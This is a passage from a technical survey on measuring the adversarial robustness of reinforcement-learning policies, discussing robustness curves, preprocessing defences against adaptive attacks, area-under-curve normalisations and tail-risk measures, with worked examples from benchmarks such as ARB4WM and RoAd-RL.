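The curriculum-trained policy has the highest return in every column, so a policy can be robust at large ε without losing return at small ε. However, it had four rounds of training, while each adversarially trained policy had one, so some of its lead may come from the extra training.

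BankHeist gives more direct evidence because Wu and Vorobeychik measured one policy before and after further training. The original policy, from the RADIAL curriculum, had a curve with a wide flat part, with returns of 1,226 at 5/255 and 1,224 at 10/255, followed by a drop to 229 at 15/255. After further training on attacked frames at limits up to 15/255, its returns were lower at 5/255 (1,093) and 10/255 (1,011) but higher at 15/255 (962). The new curve slopes gradually instead of dropping suddenly, and it crosses the original between 10/255 and 15/255. Which version is better depends on how likely the larger perturbations are.

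Some curves cross for reasons less related to the defences. In Freeway, SA-DQN scored lower than a curriculum policy at every perturbation limit below 20/255, but at 20/255 it scored 20.0 and the curriculum policy scored 17.4. An agent that always moves forward would probably score close to 20.0, so SA-DQN may have scored higher by moving forward regardless of the traffic.

Differences between training runs can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* trained each method 21 times on Hopper. Under the PA-AD attack, the set of policies had a higher median return than WocaR-PPO (2,896 against 2,579), but WocaR-PPO had the higher best run (3,284 against 3,057). If an evaluator has one policy per method and the curves cross, the crossing describes only those two policies. A claim about the methods requires several runs of each, with the same crossing in most pairs of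 runs.

### Defences that clean the input

Preprocessing leaves the network as it is, so the evaluator can draw the curve for the same policy with and without the defence. In ARB4WM, Zhang and colleagues test methods such as compressing the camera image, smoothing it and adding noise. They measure the vertical gap between the two curves with a recovery score:

recovery = (D − U) / (C − U)

Recovery is (D − U)/(C − U), where C is the clean return, U is the return under attack without the defence, and D is the return under attack with it. If an agent succeeds in every episode without an attack, in 20% under attack, and in 80% under attack with the defence, the recovery is (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.75. A score of 1 means the defence has restored clean performance, and a score below 0 means the agent does worse under attack with the defence than without it.

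A high recovery may only mean that the attacker didn't know about the defence. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeat the attack with an adaptive attacker, who calculates the perturbation for the image after preprocessing. Some preprocessing steps have no usable gradient, so the attacker replaces them with a smooth approximation. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. The adaptive gap is recovery under the ordinary attack minus recovery under the adaptive one. If the adaptive attacker in the example lowers the defended success rate to 30%, the recovery falls to 0.125 and the gap is 0.625. In ARB4WM's tests, preprocessing recovered only a limited part of the lost performance under adaptive attacks.

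Knowing the defence can help an attacker. For example, rounding, one of the methods in the library by Mohan and colleagues, can reduce 8-bit brightness values to 4 bits, which groups them into 16 levels of 16 values each. Most small changes then have no effect, because a pixel in the middle of a level stays in that level, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can concentrate on pixels at the edge of a level. If brightness values are evenly spread, one pixel in eight is at an edge. With ε = 1/255, the attacker can change such a pixel by one step to move it to the next level, which changes the policy's input at that pixel by 16 steps.

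When the attacker does not know about a preprocessing defence, the curve may have a flat part that disappears once the attacker adapts to the defence. Plotting the curves for both attackers shows this more clearly than reporting the gap between them, because the gap is an average over values of ε.

The recovery score is also undefined at ε = 0, where C and U are equal and the formula divides by zero, so it leaves out any clean performance lost by adding the defence. It is unstable where the attack does little damage. With 20 episodes, one extra success raises D by 0.05. If C is 1, this raises the recovery by about 0.06 when U is 0.2, but by 1 when U is 0.95, which is the whole distance between no recovery and full recovery.

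### Other kinds of perturbation

A policy with a high, flat curve under an ℓ∞ limit may still fail when the input changes in another way. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) found that adversarially trained policies can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes such as blurring, rotation or altered brightness and contrast.

This is consistent with the ℓ∞ curves. Making every pixel 5 steps brighter is permitted at ε = 5/255, so the ideal curve at that limit already allows for it. Making every pixel 40 steps brighter is beyond the range of a curve that ends at 25/255, even though a person would hardly find the game harder to play. Rotating a picture by a few degrees also looks like a small change to a person, but it can put a bright pixel where a dark one was. That may change the pixel by nearly the full brightness range, which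 is a very large perturbation under the ℓ∞ norm.

An evaluator can draw more curves, for example with the angle of rotation or the amount of blur on the horizontal axis. If the attacker may choose any rotation up to a limit, the ideal curve can't rise as the limit increases, but a plot of the return at fixed angles, such as exactly 5 or 10 degrees, may go up and down.

Each added curve measures robustness to only one kind of change, but changes can occur together. A robot's camera might be slightly tilted while someone perturbs its images. To test this, the evaluator can plot the ℓ∞ curve with the tilt fixed at, say, 5 degrees. If this curve starts at the same height as the original but drops much sooner, the tilt has made the policy easier to attack but hasn't lowered its performance without an attack.

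## Summarising a curve in one number

A study that combines many agents, attacks and defences can produce hundreds of robustness curves, so researchers often reduce each curve to a single number, usually the area under the curve (AUC). For an image classifier, the AUC equals the mean critical epsilon.

### The area and its two normalisations

Suppose an evaluator has measured performance R₀, R₁, …, R_K at the limits ε₀ < ε₁ < … < ε_K. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area under each piece:

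AUC = Σₖ (εₖ₊₁ − εₖ) · (Rₖ + Rₖ₊₁)/2

If a policy earns a return of 900 at ε = 0, 700 at 0.02 and 500 at 0.04, the area under the curve is 0.02 × 800 + 0.02 × 600 = 28. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.04, gives the curve's average height, 700. To compare tasks with different rewards, the evaluator also has to divide by a reference return. Two benchmarks published in June 2026 use different reference returns.

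In ARB4WM, Zhang and colleagues divide by a fixed maximum of 1,000 for Control Suite returns and 1 for MetaWorld success rates. In RoAd-RL, Mohan and colleagues divide by the area for the same agent without an attack. Since ε has no effect on an agent that isn't attacked, that area is the clean return multiplied by the width of the ε range.

The choice can reverse a ranking when clean returns differ:

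| Policy | ε = 0 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | Average height | Divided by 1,000 | Divided by own clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 700 | 500 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 600 | 550 | 400 | 525 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Policy A earns more than policy B at every perturbation limit, but B scores higher when each policy's return is divided by its own clean return. That score measures how much of its clean performance a policy keeps, which is useful for comparing attacks or defences on one policy. Someone choosing between two policies needs to divide both returns by the same fixed maximum.

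### ARB4WM's areas

Zhang and colleagues call their score "clean-normalized", but they divide by a fixed maximum, so an agent with a low clean score still gets a lower area. The table shows their areas for the dynamics-consistency attack, along with a second version that divides each agent's average area by its average clean score.

| Agent | MetaWorld, fixed maximum | MetaWorld, own clean score | Control Suite, fixed maximum | Control Suite, own clean score |
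|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.402 | 0.426 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.651 | 0.664 | 0.421 | 0.453 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.382 | 0.423 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.389 | 0.401 | 0.301 | 0.350 |

On MetaWorld, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE swap ranks, but their scores are so close that sampling error could also reverse the order. On the Control Suite, Dreamer's lead over Dreamer-InfoNCE shrinks from 0.020 to 0.003, so most of the lead came from Dreamer's better clean score.

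R2-Dreamer has the highest overall score, averaged over noise and the five attacks, on both benchmarks, and Dreamer-Pro has the lowest. These are the separate areas for R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE, all with the fixed maximum:

| Perturbation | MetaWorld: R2-Dreamer | MetaWorld: Dreamer-InfoNCE | Control Suite: R2-Dreamer | Control Suite: Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 |
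| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.519 | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 0.304 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.421 | 0.382 |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.313 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.391 | 0.354 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.590 | 0.452 | 0.406 |

On MetaWorld, R2-Dreamer leads the other agent by 0.038 on average over the five attacks. Including noise in the average reduces the lead to 0.022.

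Zhang and colleagues also rank the agents by a broader score, which gives a weight of 0.55 to the area under the curve for full-length attacks and 0.15 each to first-half attacks, attacks on every second frame and recovery with input defences. They first rescale each measure so that the best and worst agents are at opposite ends of the same scale. A difference of 0.02 between the best and worst agents on one measure can then count as much as a difference of 0.2 on another with the same weight. Adding a fifth agent could also change the scores of the other four.

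### Equal areas from different curves

Suppose an abrupt policy keeps full performance up to ε = 0.05 and then fails completely, while a gradual policy declines linearly from full performance at ε = 0 to zero performance at ε = 0.10. Over this range, both have a normalised area of 0.5. But at ε = 0.04 the abrupt policy scores 1.0 and the gradual one 0.6, and at ε = 0.07 the abrupt policy scores 0 and the gradual one 0.3.

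The area is the right summary for someone who thinks the attacker's limit is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. If the limit is known to be below 0.05, the average is 1.0 for the abrupt policy and 0.75 for the gradual one. If it is known to be between 0.05 and 0.10, the averages are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

The area therefore depends on the upper end of the range as well as on the curve. ARB4WM's experiments on attack timing stop at 0.12, while its test of whether perturbations computed on one agent also work on another continues to 0.16, so areas from the two are not comparable. In the transfer test, Zhang and colleagues report one minus the normalised area as the drop caused by the attack. If the area is normalised using a fixed maximum score of 1,000, an agent with a clean score of 859, Dreamer-Pro's average on the Control Suite, would show a drop of 0.14 even if the perturbations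 had no effect.

The estimated area also depends on the spacing of the measured points. If the evaluator measures only at 0, 0.05 and 0.10, the abrupt policy scores 1, 1 and 0, and the trapezoidal rule gives it a normalised area of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The gradual policy still gets 0.5, so the abrupt one appears clearly better. Measuring at every 0.01 reduces the abrupt policy's area to 0.55. For a curve that never rises, the error from each interval is at most half the interval's width multiplied by the drop across it, so extra points are most useful where the curve falls steeply.

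### RoAd-RL

Mohan and colleagues trained agents on two tasks with each of three algorithms: DQN, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, used here for continuous actions). In LunarLander the agent lands a spacecraft and observes eight numbers, and in Highway it drives in traffic and observes 25.

They tested the six agents under four attack settings and eight defence settings, which makes 192 configurations. The attack settings were no attack, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential values in each iteration. The defence settings were no defence and seven ways of cleaning the observation. They ran 120 episodes at each of five limits (0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05), or 600 per configuration and 115,200 overall.

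These are the LunarLander scores for DQN and SAC, where 1 means the agent's own clean performance. Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations.

| Defence | DQN, FGSM | DQN, PGD | DQN, JSMA | SAC, FGSM | SAC, PGD | SAC, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Temporal smoothing | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.885 | 0.970 | 0.752 | 0.837 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.728 | 0.804 | 0.813 | 0.827 | 0.556 | 0.663 |
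| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.547 | 0.429 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.346 | 0.285 |
| Outlier clipping | −0.453 | −0.467 | −0.499 | −0.862 | −0.846 | −0.851 |
| Attack detector | −2.018 | −2.019 | −2.027 | −0.633 | −0.634 | −0.737 |

PGD does the most damage to SAC, and temporal smoothing raises SAC's score under this attack from 0.590 to 0.752. Mohan and colleagues describe this as a recovery of about 27%, measured relative to 0.590. The gain is about 40% of the performance that the attack removed. For DQN under FGSM, smoothing adds only 0.012, or about three points of return per episode, which could easily be due to chance.

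Several defences do more harm than the attacks. Rounding lowers every score in the table, while outlier clipping and the detector make every score negative. DQN's score with the detector is nearly the same under all three attacks, so the detector probably causes most of the loss. It replaces any observation that looks suspicious with the last one it accepted, which may leave the agent acting on an outdated position.

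The score can be negative because LunarLander returns can be negative. Dividing by the clean return also makes the score depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. SAC's best average return in training was 286. If its clean return in the tests was the same, PGD reduced the average to about 169, which gives a score of 0.59. Adding 200 points to every episode would raise the score to 369/486 = 0.76, even though the policy's behaviour would be the same. Subtracting the floor from both returns before dividing would solve this problem, if the floor is known.

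The problem is worst for an agent with a clean return near zero. The PPO agent on LunarLander scored 1.28 under FGSM, 1.43 under PGD and 1.47 under JSMA without a defence, and −11.7 with the detector. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading the scores above 1 as robustness, since the agent was already weak and small perturbations sometimes helped it by chance. Its best average in training was 122.5, but its clean return in the tests may have been much lower. If it was about 47, the detector would have brought PPO down to roughly −550, the same level as DQN, and the score of 1.47 would be a gain of only 22 points for an agent more than 200 points behind DQN.

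FGSM harms DQN more than PGD does, although PGD can find every perturbation that FGSM finds. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to push the observation into a region where the agent decides differently. That may explain why FGSM works, but it doesn't explain why PGD does less harm. A more likely cause is that PGD takes ten steps of size ε/10, which can leave some values short of the limit, as in ARB4WM. Because FGSM does more harm, DQN's area under the ideal curve is at most about 0.79, whatever its PGD score.

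Comparisons between DQN and SAC need care because the library attacks agents with discrete actions under an ℓ∞ limit and agents with continuous actions under an ℓ2 limit. With eight values per observation, an ℓ∞ limit allows changes up to √8 ≈ 2.8 times as long as an ℓ2 limit of the same size. SAC lost more than DQN to PGD even under this tighter limit, so the difference would probably be larger if both were attacked under the same ℓ∞ limit.

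Half of the ε range lies in the last interval, between 0.025 and 0.05. The trapezoidal rule gives the five measured points weights of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, so nearly two thirds of the weight falls on the two largest limits. An agent that keeps full performance at 0.025 and has none at 0.05 scores 0.75 no matter where it fails between them, but its true area could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Measuring one more point at 0.0375 would halve that uncertainty.

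In Highway, the attacks had almost no effect. Without a defence, DQN scored between 0.969 and 1.001 and SAC just above 1. PPO scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, with or without any of the six defences in the published results, including the detector and 4-bit rounding. The simplest explanation is that PPO takes the same action whatever it observes. SAC's score fell to about 0.54 with temporal smoothing and about 0.16 with the detector. Mohan and colleagues conclude that temporal smoothing performs consistently well, but here it cut SAC's return by nearly half, even though the attacks alone did not lower it.

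### Other summary numbers

Several other numbers can summarise a curve or describe a point on it. The table applies them to the abrupt and gradual policies from the equal-area example.

| Question | Abrupt policy | Gradual policy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average performance for limits from 0 to 0.10? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up to which ε does performance stay at 0.8 or more? | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Up to which ε does performance stay at 0.2 or more? | 0.05 | 0.08 |
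| What is the performance at ε = 0.04? | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| What is the average over the worst tenth of episodes at ε = 0.04? | 1.0 | 0 to 0.6 |

The **critical epsilon** at a chosen performance level is the largest perturbation a policy tolerates before it falls below that level. It is useful when the performance a task requires is known. The choice of level can change which policy ranks higher. In the table, the gradual policy has the smaller critical epsilon at a level of 0.8 and the larger one at 0.2.

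*ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) sets the level at half of an image classifier's clean accuracy. The perturbation size that reduces accuracy to this level is called the "half-distortion" and is measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255. Under white-box attack, an ordinary ResNet50 image classifier had 77.9% clean accuracy and a half-distortion of 0.10, while an adversarially trained version had 60.8% and 2.56. Reporting both clean accuracy and half-distortion shows the gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy separately, whereas a single area under the curve would combine them.

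Maho and colleagues found that accuracy usually falls exponentially with the size of the perturbation, and clean accuracy and half-distortion fully determine a curve of that shape. Policy curves often have other shapes, such as the long flat part and sudden drop in Pong. The abrupt and gradual policies both fall to half performance at 0.05, so the half-distortion does not distinguish them either.

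A certified curve can be read in the same way. For a smoothed policy and a target return ξ, Wang and colleagues prove that the average return stays at or above ξ if the perturbations over the whole episode have a total ℓ2 length of at most

B = σ [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r) ]

Here r is the lowest return in the noisy test episodes without an attack, and p is a lower bound on the probability of getting at least r. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.986, the guarantee extends to B = 0.44 for a target of half r, but only to B = 0.27 for a target of 80% of r. The formula ignores any return above r, so a numerical search that uses all the returns can often prove a larger limit.

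GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) treat a failure rate of up to 5% as acceptable in *CORE-RL*. An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or exceeds a safety limit. They run 10,000 episodes at each noise setting and report the settings where an upper confidence bound on the failure rate is at most 5%. In a task where a simulated robot moves to a goal, one policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and 3.0% with Gaussian noise of 0.10 in its actions, but in 68% with the same amount of noise in its observations.

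That policy failed the requirement at every tested setting with noisy observations. Its tolerance therefore lies between 0 and 0.05, the smallest non-zero level tested. GS and colleagues also test bounded attacks, but their confidence bound applies only to the attack they ran.

**Worst-case return at one ε** is the natural choice for someone who knows the largest perturbation the attacker can make. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* uses it to compare training methods, taking the worst case over a large population of attack settings.

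A related number is the gap between clean and worst-case return. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes capping this gap during training, for example at 10% of the clean return. The true gap is hard to measure, so the method computes an upper bound on it and keeps that bound below the cap. As a summary of trained policies, the gap has the same weakness as dividing by the clean return. A policy whose return falls from 1,000 to 950 under attack meets the 10% cap, while one that falls from 5,000 to 4,000 does not, even though it still earns about four times as much as the first.

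**Tail measures.** An average return can hide a minority of disastrous episodes. *Return Capping* (2025) defines conditional value at risk (CVaR) as the average over the worst fraction α of episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example of 100 episodes where the mean safety cost is 10 but the ten most costly episodes average 100. If costs cannot be negative, the other ninety episodes have zero cost. The paper recommends reading tail cost together with return, because a policy can also lower its costs by no longer doing the task.

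The gradual policy in the table averages 0.6 at ε = 0.04, but its CVaR there depends on how that average is spread across episodes. If the policy completes the task in 60% of episodes, the worst tenth are all failures and the CVaR is 0. If it earns 60% of the maximum reward in every episode, the CVaR is 0.6.

CVaR also has a worst-case interpretation, which *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses for training. It is the lowest average return an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of episodes, if it can make each episode at most 1/α times as likely (ten times for α = 0.1). But the adversary can only reweight episodes that already occur, so a policy that never fails without an attack has a perfect CVaR at ε = 0, even if a tiny perturbation would make it fail every time.

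CVaR therefore has to be measured under attack, and it can be plotted against ε like any other performance measure. RoAd-RL can calculate it, but estimating CVaR takes more episodes than estimating an average. At α = 0.1, the 120 episodes that Mohan and colleagues run at each limit leave only 12 in the tail, and ARB4WM's 20 runs per task leave two.
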